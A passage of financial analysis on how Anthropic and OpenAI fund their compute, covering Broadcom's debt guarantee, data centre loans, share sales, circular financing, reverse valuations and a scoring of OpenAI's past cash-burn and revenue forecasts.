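An outsider could easily have missed the guarantee. Broadcom (2026) didn't mention its support for the debt when it announced the deal with Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone on 9 June. It disclosed the support in a quarterly report signed the same day, in a note on events after the quarter ended (Broadcom, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors found the debt spread across four companies' filings, none of them Anthropic's, and Augment describes a structure intended to keep the debt off the balance sheet. A forecaster should count Anthropic's rent as a compute cost and leave the $34.5 billion out of Anthropic's funding gap, since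 the rent repays the loan.

### The $15.2 billion of data centre loans

Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for the chips, with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. Each leases its site to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the space to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

At Lake Mariner, a 378-megawatt site, the developer TeraWulf has promised to pay for completing the buildings. Fluidstack then rents them for ten years, with options to extend. If Fluidstack misses payments, Google can either pay the rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

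Lake Mariner's $3.2 billion of debt pays 7.75%, well above the rate on the A2-rated chip loan. Google's support starts only when each lease does, so the lenders depend on TeraWulf until a building is finished. Epoch AI suggests that construction risk and the limits on Google's support explain the high rate. The site has no comparable debt without Google's support, so nobody can say how much that support lowered the rate.

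The five loans come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt. That is about three-quarters of the $14 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI's cost model implies for buildings and electrical equipment, so the developers probably have to raise the rest from other sources.

### Whether finance will limit compute growth

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, and the case study supports this. Investors accepted $4.5 billion of direct exposure to Anthropic and its chips. TradeInformer's *Apollo leads $35 billion Broadcom AI financing tied to Anthropic expansion* reports that the lead investors passed roughly half of the debt on to others, so interest went beyond the leads. Seven months after HSBC's warning about nervous lenders, investors were willing to fund what Apollo called the largest private financing ever.

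The study is a weaker test of whether lenders will lend against future growth than Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI says much of the financing came together before Anthropic's revenue spiked. But the chip loan is more than two-thirds of the total, and Broadcom dates its guarantee to 8 June, after Anthropic's run-rate had passed $47 billion. The lenders may have started negotiating much earlier, but by the time they committed, Anthropic was far larger than when it announced the plan.

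The rent would have to be roughly $8.2 billion a year to repay $34.5 billion over five years at an average interest rate of about 6%, if the chips are worth nothing at the end.

| Anthropic's run-rate | Share needed for the chip rent |
|---|---|
| $9 billion (end of 2025) | 91% |
| $47 billion (May 2026) | 17% |
| $80 billion (October 2026, estimated) | 10% |

Epoch AI expects labs to finance much larger projects "if the frontier labs and market continue to grow". Anthropic has met that condition so far, but OpenAI stopped meeting it in the autumn.

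Suppliers' ability to give guarantees could limit how much labs can raise, even if revenue keeps growing. Broadcom and its partners want their platform to support more than 20 GW by the end of 2028, for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $24 billion per gigawatt, so the equipment for 20 GW would cost $480 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of the debt as in the first deal, its exposure would approach $400 billion. Broadcom generates about $40 billion of cash a year from its operations and already has $66.7 billion of debt.

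Broadcom's exposure at any one time would be somewhat lower, because it shrinks as the labs pay their rent. Lenders might also ask for less support once the labs have a record of paying on the first leases. Still, 20 GW on the original terms looks well beyond what Broadcom could credibly guarantee, so the platform needs either more guarantors or labs that can borrow on their own credit.

OpenAI may soon provide a harder test of Epoch AI's conclusion. PureSource News reports that Broadcom has a contract to deploy 1.3 GW for OpenAI in 2027, as part of a plan for 10 GW by 2029. At the same price per gigawatt, the equipment for 1.3 GW would cost about $31 billion. Epoch AI's conclusion looks sound for Anthropic for the next year or two, but for OpenAI it depends more on sales picking up, because OpenAI's operations are still using up cash.

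### Anthropic's share offering and OpenAI's unfinished round

Share sales in the autumn of 2026 went very differently for the two labs.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial plan | 825 million shares at $70–78, or $58–64 billion | $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion |
| Final or revised terms | 1,127 million shares at $83, or $93.5 billion | Up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion |
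| Sold separately to suppliers | $26.0 billion | – |
| Raised by early December | $119.5 billion | About $11 billion |

The initial plan comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. The final figures come from Anthropic's (2026) announcement that the sale had closed. Early reports put the offering at $81 billion because they left out the extra shares the underwriters had an option to buy. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of stock, so Anthropic received roughly $117.6 billion before fees.

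That gives Anthropic about $264 billion in cash and available credit. If its revenue stopped growing, the money would last about six months longer than the $228 billion assumed in the earlier test.

OpenAI began its funding round in September and cut its target after demand fell short. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays the Financial Times's report that the company has secured $11 billion and given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part, and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting".

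Part of the difference is that Anthropic's investors had a prospectus with audited accounts and can sell their shares on the stock market. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that OpenAI's investors complained about how little they could see of its finances and how fast it was spending. The timing was also poor, because AI shares had been falling. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing.

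The slow progress of OpenAI's round probably reflects resistance to the price more than an inability to raise money at all. The $1.25 trillion valuation is 47% above what investors paid in March, and the round has coincided with two months of flat revenue. Anthropic also had to compromise on price, listing at about $1.5 trillion after early expectations of $2 trillion. OpenAI's $130 billion gives it time to accept a lower valuation or wait for its own listing, which Forlini reports it plans for 2027.

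### Circular financing

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought the $26.0 billion of Anthropic shares sold outside the public offering. All seven supply chips, memory or computing capacity to the AI industry. Critics call such arrangements *circular financing*, because a supplier gives a customer money that the customer spends on the supplier's products. The supplier reports higher sales, which can look like strong demand even if few customers outside the arrangement are buying.

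Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* (2026) describes an AI market in which each company's investment feeds the next and relatively little revenue comes from outside. Guarantees can have a similar effect, even though no money moves at first. *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, in The Information, calls the Anthropic deal a risky way for Broadcom to sell more chips. It compares the deal to Nvidia's financing of its customers but notes that Broadcom has less money than Nvidia to absorb losses.

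OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, which is both its shareholder and its supplier, show how the circle works in the accounts.

| | OpenAI's accounts | Microsoft's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft invests | More cash, no revenue | An investment, no expense |
| OpenAI pays Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025 | Costs, including $10.6 billion of R&D | Mostly revenue |
| OpenAI makes a loss | Operating loss of $20.9 billion, plus other charges | A share of the loss, below operating profit |

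Suppose OpenAI uses investors' money to buy another $1 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Microsoft's revenue and OpenAI's loss each rise by $1 billion. Because Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, it records around $270 million of that loss as its own. This charge reduces Microsoft's net profit, but not its revenue or operating profit, which analysts usually use to judge demand for its cloud.

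These purchases were real, and Microsoft's own money can't have paid for most of them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI over several years, less than OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 alone. The rest had to come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

A supplier can lend to customers without inflating demand. Carmakers do it routinely, and if a customer repays the loan from its own sales, the purchase was genuine. The danger is that the supplier records a sale now to a customer that can pay only by raising more money later. Around 2000, the telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to new telephone companies, many of which went bankrupt. The equipment makers' earlier sales had been a poor guide to how much equipment the market could support.

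These deals can also include hidden discounts. HSBC expected OpenAI to raise $26 billion by selling AMD shares, which OpenAI can acquire almost for free as it installs AMD's chips. The shares are in effect a rebate on the chips. US accounting rules generally require a supplier to subtract such a rebate from revenue, but the headline value of an order may not reflect it.

One way to measure the problem is by the share of a lab's operating costs that its revenue covers. In the third quarter of 2026, that share was about 97% for Anthropic and 43% for OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from companies inside the circle, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft use its models. Even so, the criticism applies much more strongly to OpenAI, whose suppliers would lose a lot of business if investors stopped covering its losses.

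OpenAI replies that "capital is committed in tranches against real demand signals", so it can expand without promising too much too early. That is hard to reconcile with its reported $750 billion of compute commitments, unless it can cancel many of them.

Anthropic's defenders have better evidence, because the company's compute shortage in 2026 shows that it wasn't buying machines merely to support its suppliers' sales. Suppliers also provided only about 22% of the money from its November share sales. The suppliers' $26.0 billion would pay for about eight months of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, while the company's commitments run for nearly two decades.

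### Who would bear the losses

If Anthropic stopped paying for its leased TPUs, the loss would depend on what the chips could still earn. Suppose Anthropic owed $24 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders and $4 billion to the B lenders when it defaulted, and Broadcom chose to sell the chips.

| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | B lenders lose | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26 billion | 0 | $2 billion | 0 |
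| $12 billion | $12 billion | $4 billion | 0 |
| $4 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion | 0 |

The low prices are most likely in a general slump, when other labs would also have spare machines. Broadcom's chip sales would then fall just as it had to pay. In May 2026 it had $128 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for inventory and nearly all due in 2027 and 2028, so a slump could cost it far more than the $29 billion guarantee. If Broadcom couldn't pay, the losses would reach the A1 and A2 lenders. Part of Apollo's business is retirement savings, and Blackstone invested through its credit and insurance arm, so some of the risk may fall on insurers.

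Fluidstack would lose its income from Anthropic but still owe rent on the data centres. Google would cover part of any missed rent, and the developers and their lenders would bear the rest. Google could also lose money on its Anthropic shares and cloud contracts. SpaceX could use the machines it rents to Anthropic for its own models.

It is harder to say who would lose if OpenAI missed its payments, because the terms of most of its contracts are private. Oracle is an obvious candidate, given its debts and its $300 billion contract with OpenAI. Microsoft could lose sales and the value of its stake in OpenAI. CoreWeave and other companies that rent out AI chips are also exposed. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on the day OpenAI's flat revenue became public, though trouble at Nvidia was also pulling AI shares down.

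## Working back from a valuation to the revenue it requires

Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so buyers were counting on the company to grow much larger. A reverse valuation estimates how much revenue it would need to justify the price.

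In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026), Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers calculated the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would each need in ten years to justify their valuations. He started from the valuations at which OpenAI raised money in March 2026 ($852 billion) and Anthropic in May ($965 billion).

### The formula

The method values a company by the cash it will generate, with later cash counting for less. How much less depends on the *discount rate*, the yearly return investors require. At 15%, $100 due in ten years is worth $25 today, and at 10% it is worth $39.

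**λP = Σ Rₜmₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ + q × R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g) ÷ ((r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰)**

The sum covers the discounted cash flows of years one to ten. The rest of the formula is the *terminal value*, which covers all later years and assumes that cash flow then grows slowly forever.

| Symbol | Meaning | Peterson's main case |
|---|---|---|
| P | Price of the whole company | $852 billion or $965 billion |
| λ | Share of the price that pays for the operating business | 1 |
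| R₀ | Starting revenue, as a yearly rate | $24 billion or $47 billion |
| Rₜ | Revenue in year t, growing by the same percentage each year from R₀ to R₁₀ | R₁₀ is the unknown |
| mₜ | Free cash flow as a share of revenue in year t | Rises evenly from −10% to 25% |
| r | Discount rate | 15% |
| g | Growth in cash flow after year ten | 2% |
| q | Share of the terminal value that counts | 1 |

In this case OpenAI needs revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion. Working through Anthropic's path shows where the value comes from:

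| Anthropic, $ billion | Revenue | Cash margin | Cash flow | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 66 | −6.5% | −4 | −4 |
| Year 5 | 263 | 7.5% | 20 | 10 |
| Year 8 | 738 | 18% | 133 | 43 |
| Year 10 | 1,469 | 25% | 367 | 91 |
| All ten years | | | | 253 |
| Everything after year 10 | | | | 712 |

For both labs, about three-quarters of the value comes after year ten. So the price depends mostly on whether a company that now replaces its best model every few months will still be strong in the late 2030s.

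Revenue would have to grow 41% a year at Anthropic and 49% at OpenAI. Both companies have grown faster than that so far, but they would have to sustain these rates for a decade. The required revenues are in mid-2030s dollars. If inflation averaged 2.5%, Anthropic's $1.47 trillion would be worth about $1.15 trillion in today's dollars.

### Which assumptions matter most

With a 10% discount rate and a 40% cash margin, the required revenue falls by about three-quarters, to $347 billion for OpenAI and $386 billion for Anthropic. Peterson's other cases show how much each assumption contributes.

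| Required revenue in year ten, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1,321 | 1,469 |
| Discount rate of 10% | 571 | 638 |
| Mature cash margin of 40% | 797 | 879 |
| Both of these changes | 347 | 386 |
| Negative cash flow for five years, then zero for one | 1,440 | 1,634 |
| Half the terminal value | 2,168 | 2,389 |
| Operations worth only 75% of the price | 982 | 1,090 |

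The discount rate matters most because it affects the terminal value twice. A lower rate raises the year-ten value of all later cash flows, and it also reduces the discount applied when converting that value to today's money. At a 15% rate, each dollar of year-ten cash flow adds $1.94 to today's value through the terminal value. At 10%, it adds $4.92.

Peterson gives no detailed case for either 10% or 15%, but the debt market is a rough guide. Lenders who relied on Anthropic's chip rent without Broadcom's guarantee received 8.5%. Shareholders are paid after lenders and usually expect more, so 10% looks low for Anthropic, but 15% may be too high for a company that has just raised well over $100 billion. The right rate for OpenAI is presumably higher than Anthropic's because OpenAI depends more on new investment.

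The cash margin is the share of revenue left after all operating costs, taxes, model development and capital spending. For comparison, Peterson cites ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription and turned 34.5% of its 2025 revenue into cash, and the consulting firm Accenture, which turned 15.6%. Subtracting share-based pay lowers those figures to 19.7% and 12.6%. A 40% margin would therefore exceed that of ServiceNow, a successful software company that doesn't have to train frontier models. Anthropic also has to pay cloud marketplaces, which handled 47% of its sales in 2025 and kept about 16% of those sales, or 7.6% of its total revenue.

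Lowering the assumed margin raises the required revenue by more than an equal increase in margin would reduce it. At a 15% margin instead of 25%, the two labs' combined requirement rises from $2.79 trillion to $4.85 trillion. Competition from cheaper models could lower margins, because a lab that has to match their prices keeps less of each dollar even if its customers stay. New Constructs' *Danger Zone The Price Is Not Right For Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) argues that rival models perform as well as the labs' own, which it says cost up to 23 times as much per output token.

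Doubling starting revenue lowers the required revenue by only 2–3%, so Anthropic's growth since May does little to justify its valuation directly. That growth does help if it makes investors more confident about later growth.

### What OpenAI's early losses add

Peterson's starting margin of −10% doesn't fit Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's free cash flow in the first half of 2026 was about 21% of revenue, helped by the timing of payments. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 on revenue of about $35 billion, a margin of roughly −130%.

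In the main case, OpenAI generates a net $14.6 billion over the first five years, whereas the company has projected burning $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Spreading that cash burn evenly over the first five years raises the revenue required in year ten by 24%, to $1.63 trillion. The requirement is $1.72 trillion if all the burn falls in year one and $1.55 trillion if it all falls in year five. With the lower discount rate and higher margin, the burn raises the requirement from $347 billion to $443 billion.

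The evenly spread losses have a present value of about $186 billion, which later cash flows have to cover in addition to the $852 billion price.

### Why PitchBook's figure is lower

PitchBook made a similar calculation in June 2026, but for 2030, and found that Anthropic's $965 billion price required revenue of $345–450 billion that year. It assumed a 12% discount rate and 3% annual growth in cash flow after 2030. If Anthropic generated $130 billion of cash in 2030, the cash flows from 2031 onwards would be worth about $1.49 trillion at the end of 2030. Discounting that for four years gives about $945 billion, close to the price. PitchBook's own range was $120–135 billion of cash in 2030, which it divided by a cash margin of 30–35% to get the revenue.

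Replacing Peterson's assumptions with PitchBook's, one step at a time, accounts for the difference:

| Anthropic at $965 billion | Required revenue |
|---|---|
| Peterson's main case | $1,469 billion in year ten |
| Fast growth ends after year five | $815 billion in year five |
| Discount rate of 12%, later growth of 3% | about $516 billion |
| Mature cash margin of 32.5% | about $393 billion |

Shortening the period of fast growth reduces the required revenue the most, but it doesn't make the target easier to reach, since reaching $815 billion in five years takes growth of 77% a year instead of 41%. Reaching PitchBook's final range takes growth of 62–73% a year from a base of $50 billion. When "$1.47 trillion" and "$345 billion" are quoted for the same company at the same price, the first thing to check is the year each figure is for.

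PitchBook also concluded that Anthropic would need a gross margin of 40–50%, counting both inference and research compute as costs. On this measure, Anthropic's margin reached 52% in the second quarter and fell back to 42% in the third, which is still within the range. PitchBook had warned that a third-quarter reversal would mean the earlier improvement was partly due to timing. Peterson cites a report of a gross margin above 80%, but that figure excludes model training and the cloud companies' share.

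PitchBook valued Anthropic at $180–290 billion with a margin below 35%. Its optimistic case assumed a margin of at least 55% and 2030 revenue of $400–500 billion, which gave a valuation of $1.15–1.65 trillion.

### The requirement at late-2026 prices

Anthropic's offering price falls between two that Peterson tested, so we can estimate the revenue it requires. We can do the same for the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking.

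| Required revenue in year ten | 15% discount rate, 25% margin | 10% discount rate, 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at $1.5 trillion | about $2.3 trillion | about $610 billion |
| OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | about $2.0 trillion | about $520 billion |

Part of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion price pays for its cash. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) puts the company's cash at $114 billion before the offering, which raised about $118 billion more. Subtracting both leaves about $1.27 trillion for the business itself and lowers the requirement to around $1.95 trillion or $510 billion. On PitchBook's method, the full $1.5 trillion price needs roughly $540–700 billion of revenue in 2030. Even if Anthropic met its 2028 target of about $195 billion, revenue would have to grow by 66–89% a year for the next two years.

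The valuation depends on which shares a forecaster counts. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, found that the prospectus supported both values before the final pricing. The $1.5 trillion figure appears to be *fully diluted*, meaning it includes shares that staff and other holders have a right to receive later. It is the better figure for estimating the required revenue, because those people will also have a claim on the future cash.

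Aswath Damodaran, a valuation specialist at New York University, worked forwards from revenue to value. He projected revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036 with an operating margin between 27% and 28%, which gave a value of $1.48 trillion, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). Peterson's formula gives almost the same combination of price and revenue with a 10% discount rate and a 25% margin. Damodaran's projections for 2036 revenue ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best, so although he supported the price, he allowed for revenue far below what it requires.

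New Constructs, an investment research firm, used reverse valuation to argue the opposite. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports the firm's finding that Anthropic would need profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion price, and its view that the company might be worth only $144 billion. Both analysts agree that only an extraordinary business could justify the price, but they differ on how likely Anthropic is to become one.

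### Whether selling model access could be enough

Subscriptions would supply little of this revenue. Peterson imagines OpenAI with 200 million paying consumers, about four times the number it reported in February 2026, and 100 million business seats, about eleven times the number reported then. At plausible prices, these subscriptions would bring in $52.8 billion a year. To justify the $852 billion valuation, usage-based sales would have to supply another $295 billion in the favourable case and $1.27 trillion in the main case.

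Another test compares the required revenue with possible total customer spending. Peterson supposes that people and businesses spend $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036. The two labs would need 56% of that in the main case and 15% in the favourable one. At the late-2026 prices, the shares rise to about 86% and 23%.

The labs' combined run-rate of about $130 billion is roughly 13% of the $1.04 trillion of such spending that the research firm Gartner forecast for 2026. In the favourable case at the earlier valuations, the labs could nearly reach the requirement by keeping their share of a market that grew by 17% a year. In the main case, they would need most of that market. Gartner's total may count some payments between businesses more than once, so the labs' true share today could be higher.

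### Income beyond model access

A lab could also earn money from what its models accomplish. In January 2026, OpenAI's Sarah Friar proposed licensing and payment by results for scientific work. Besides charging a drug company for tokens, a lab might receive a fee when a drug passes a trial and a *royalty*, or percentage of sales, once it reaches the market.

Royalties would add more to a valuation than the same amount of model sales, because they cost little to collect. If nearly all the royalty income were cash, $1 billion of it would be worth about as much as $4 billion of model sales at a 25% margin. But a 5% royalty on a drug with $10 billion of yearly sales brings in only $500 million a year. Anthropic would need more than 700 such drugs to generate the $367 billion of cash that Peterson's main case requires in year ten.

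There is little evidence so far that the labs have secured such terms. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments that Ginkgo Bioworks ran in its automated laboratory, cutting the cost of making one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, but neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share. Anthropic reportedly bought the biotech start-up Coefficient Bio, which could let Anthropic keep the profits from its own discoveries, though it would then also have to pay for trials and failures.

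OpenAI already has a stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting and IT services businesses. It also controls the OpenAI Deployment Company, which helps customers install AI. A minority stake entitles a lab to only part of a business's profits, so a forecaster shouldn't add all of the business's sales to the lab's revenue. Outside investors in the Deployment Company reportedly have a minimum return of 17.5%, which leaves less for OpenAI.

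Services are a large market with thin margins. Accenture, one of the largest services firms, generated $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what either lab needs in the main case. Customers may also keep the gains for themselves. The robot maker Figure, for example, stopped using OpenAI's models in 2025 and developed its own because it wanted AI built around its own machines.

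Anthropic's prospectus puts more weight on AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or *recursive self-improvement*, in which models do much of the work of building better models. This could increase revenue by making models useful for more kinds of work, and raise the cash margin by making them cheaper to develop and run. If it raised Anthropic's mature margin from 25% to 40%, the revenue required at a $965 billion valuation would fall from $1.47 trillion to $879 billion.

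Whether Anthropic would keep that gain depends on its rivals. According to Mowshowitz, the company also claims it will lose to competitors if it doesn't achieve this. That suggests the other labs are pursuing the same thing, so competition could force Anthropic to pass much of the saving on to customers through lower prices. Peterson similarly argues that faster progress is profitable only if customers pay for it.

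### What the whole industry would need

Other analysts have asked how much revenue would repay the industry's total spending on AI infrastructure. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia started with Nvidia's expected yearly sales. He doubled them to cover the cost of the rest of the data centre, then doubled them again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin.

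In its *Technology Report 2025*, the consultancy Bain in effect assumed that cloud companies can afford to spend about a quarter of their revenue on capital investment. JPMorgan's analysts calculated the revenue that would give investors a 10% return.

| Estimate | Date | Spending to repay | Yearly revenue required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | June 2024 | Nvidia sales of $150 billion a year | $600 billion |
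| Bain | September 2025 | Capital spending of $500 billion a year by 2030 | $2 trillion by 2030 |
| JPMorgan | November 2025 | About $5 trillion invested by 2030 | $650 billion, indefinitely |

JPMorgan's requirement looks low for such a large investment. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre owner needs about 22 cents a year for each dollar invested, mainly because the chips have to be replaced. That would be $1.1 trillion a year on $5 trillion. JPMorgan's figure would make more sense if much of the money went into buildings and power equipment, which last longer than chips.

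More recent estimates are higher. In September 2026, the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings argued that the revenue needed to close the gap looked "implausibly large" (*AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*). They estimated that the biggest cloud companies would need $13–18 trillion in revenue over ten years. In October, their *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* reported a comparison by Callum Williams of The Economist. The independent estimates he compared all fell between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion of additional yearly revenue by 2030, about five or six times what companies were making from AI at the time.

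That puts AI revenue in 2026 at roughly half a trillion dollars on a generous definition. That is most of Cahn's $600 billion, which seemed very distant in 2024, but spending has grown too. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, double what Bain expected for 2030. At Bain's ratio, that would now require about $4 trillion of revenue. Recent estimates agree closely, but they all start from much the same spending plans, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

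Industry totals can also count the same money twice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. Adding that dollar to the 58 cents the cloud companies received gives $1.58 of "AI revenue", though customers paid only $1. A forecaster should therefore treat the labs' $130 billion as part of the half-trillion total rather than add it.

### Why a required revenue is not a forecast

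A reverse valuation takes the price as an input, so its result can't show whether the price is right. Between May and November 2026, Anthropic's requirement in Peterson's main case rose from $1.47 trillion to about $2.3 trillion only because investors paid more for the company.

Investors may also pay more than they think the company will probably turn out to be worth. Suppose they see a 30% chance that Anthropic will be worth $4 trillion and a 70% chance that it will be worth $430 billion. The probability-weighted average is about $1.5 trillion. Investing at that valuation could be a reasonable bet, even though Anthropic would probably never earn the revenue the valuation requires.

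Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, raises the more basic objection that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago, and that the inputs to such valuations "usually matter far more than the mathematics". Peterson's results support his point about inputs, since two defensible sets of assumptions give answers that differ almost fourfold. Reverse valuation is still useful because it forces investors to state their assumptions about growth, margins and risk.

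The revenue needed to justify a valuation is also different from the revenue needed to break even. Baker (2026), in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI would need more than a trillion dollars of yearly revenue to be profitable. This confuses the two. From late 2027 to 2030, revenue of about $135 billion a year would cover Anthropic's contracted compute and its other cash costs, if those other costs stayed at their third-quarter level. With revenue of $200 billion a year, the other costs could more than quadruple and still be covered.

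## Comparing past forecasts with what happened

The periods covered by several forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have ended or nearly ended, and the results show how far off the labs and their critics have been. It is too early to check the 2030 forecasts behind the labs' valuations.

### How to score a forecast fairly

Scoring forecasts fairly requires keeping every dated version. OpenAI's estimate of its 2026 cash burn rose from $8 billion in early 2025 to $45 billion in December 2026, and anyone who kept only the last version would find no error. How far ahead a forecast was made also matters, because a forecast for 2026 made in December of that year mostly reflects what has already happened.

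A forecast should be compared with a result that measures the same thing. In November 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's revenue was "well more" than the reported $13 billion a year (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). Audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, so he was wrong if he meant recognised revenue but right if he meant the run-rate, which passed $20 billion around the end of the year.

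Cash burn also combines two forecasts, one of revenue and one of spending. Adding them back together separates the errors:

**Implied cash spending = revenue + cash burn**

In February 2026, OpenAI expected $30 billion of revenue and $25 billion of cash burn for the year, which implies $55 billion of spending. It now expects $35 billion of revenue and $45 billion of burn, which implies $80 billion of spending. The revenue forecast rose by $5 billion and the implied spending by $25 billion. This split between revenue and spending is approximate because payment timing also affects burn.

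A forecast of total revenue can be accurate even when the forecasts for individual products are wrong, because the errors can offset each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) reports that OpenAI raised its 2025 forecast for ChatGPT revenue by about $2 billion during the year but raised its total revenue forecast by only $300 million, so its other products must have been about $1.7 billion behind plan.

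### OpenAI's cash-burn forecasts

The first three columns below come from internal forecasts that The Information obtained and The Decoder tabulated. The last column comes from OpenAI's December figures, as relayed by Dina.

| OpenAI's cash flow, $ billion | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 (result) | – |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
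| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | Not reported |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | Not reported |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | Not reported |
| Total, 2026–2030 | +14 | −69 | −179 | – |

The forecasts for 2025 were good, but the burn expected for 2026 has grown more than fivefold in less than two years. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The $45 billion forecast for the year leaves about $41 billion for the other three quarters. 杨 attributes the cash burn mainly to large compute purchases and hardware development, including a custom chip and a consumer device.

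OpenAI lowered its forecast of cash burn for 2027 from $57 billion to $40 billion, so the total for the two years rose only slightly, from $82 billion to $85 billion. The implied spending for 2027 also rose, from $119 billion to $145 billion, so OpenAI did not simply move spending forward from that year. The forecast burn for 2027 fell only because OpenAI now expects revenue of $105 billion instead of $62 billion. If it spent $145 billion and earned only $62 billion, it would burn $83 billion.

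OpenAI's forecast for 2030 has stayed at around $40 billion of positive cash flow, while the company has repeatedly raised its forecast of cash burn over the preceding four years, from $27 billion to $218 billion. The stability of the 2030 figure is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

### Whether the July 2026 projection was an improvement

In July, OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Stan noted that this was an improvement on the $305 billion projected in May, but it was also about $99 billion more than the February projection.

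*OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times's report, adds that the July presentation projected about $840 billion of revenue over the five years. The February total can be estimated from The Information's report that OpenAI had raised its five-year revenue outlook by about 27%.

| OpenAI's projections for 2026–2030, $ billion | Revenue | Cash burn | Implied cash spending |
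|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 535 | 69 | 604 |
| February 2026 | about 680 | 179 | about 860 |
| May 2026 | Not reported | 305 | – |
| July 2026 | 840 | 278 | about 1,120 |

OpenAI raised its revenue forecast by about $145 billion between autumn and February, and by another $160 billion by July. Over the same two periods, its planned spending rose by roughly $255 billion and $260 billion. For each extra dollar of revenue it expected, OpenAI planned to spend an extra $1.60 to $1.80.

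The Decoder's summary of the February forecast mislabels $665 billion as OpenAI's "cumulative cash burn". The Information gives that amount as the cost of running and training OpenAI's models. Comparing it with July's $278 billion would make the burn appear to have more than halved. The $115 billion burn quoted in some 2025 articles isn't comparable with July's figure either, because it covers 2025 to 2029 and leaves out the profitable final year.

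The reason the projection improved between May and July is less clear. 鲍 suggests that sales were going better than expected, while Stan points to partners paying for more of the construction. OpenAI's revenue and spending projections from May would settle the question, but they are not public.

### OpenAI's revenue forecasts

OpenAI has mostly underestimated its revenue. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that the company expected $3.7 billion that year and $11.6 billion in 2025.

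| OpenAI's revenue, $ billion | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7 (September 2024) | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 11.6 (September 2024), 12.7 (early 2025), 13 (autumn 2025) | 13.1 |
| 2026 | 30 (autumn 2025 and February 2026), 36 (July 2026) | About 35 expected |
| 2027 | 60 (autumn 2025), 62 (February 2026), 105 (December 2026) | Not yet due |

The exact match for 2024 is weak evidence of forecasting skill because the forecast was made when the year was almost over. The forecasts made roughly a year ahead were too low by 13% for 2025 and 17% for 2026. The July forecast for 2026 looks slightly too high, because OpenAI's sales stopped growing in the autumn.

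An outside estimate of OpenAI's growth trend was no more accurate than the company's own plan. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's run-rate was growing 3.4 times a year and cited reports that the company was budgeting for about 2.2 times. The run-rate had grown about 2.5 times by the end of November, and full-year revenue should be about 2.7 times that of 2025.

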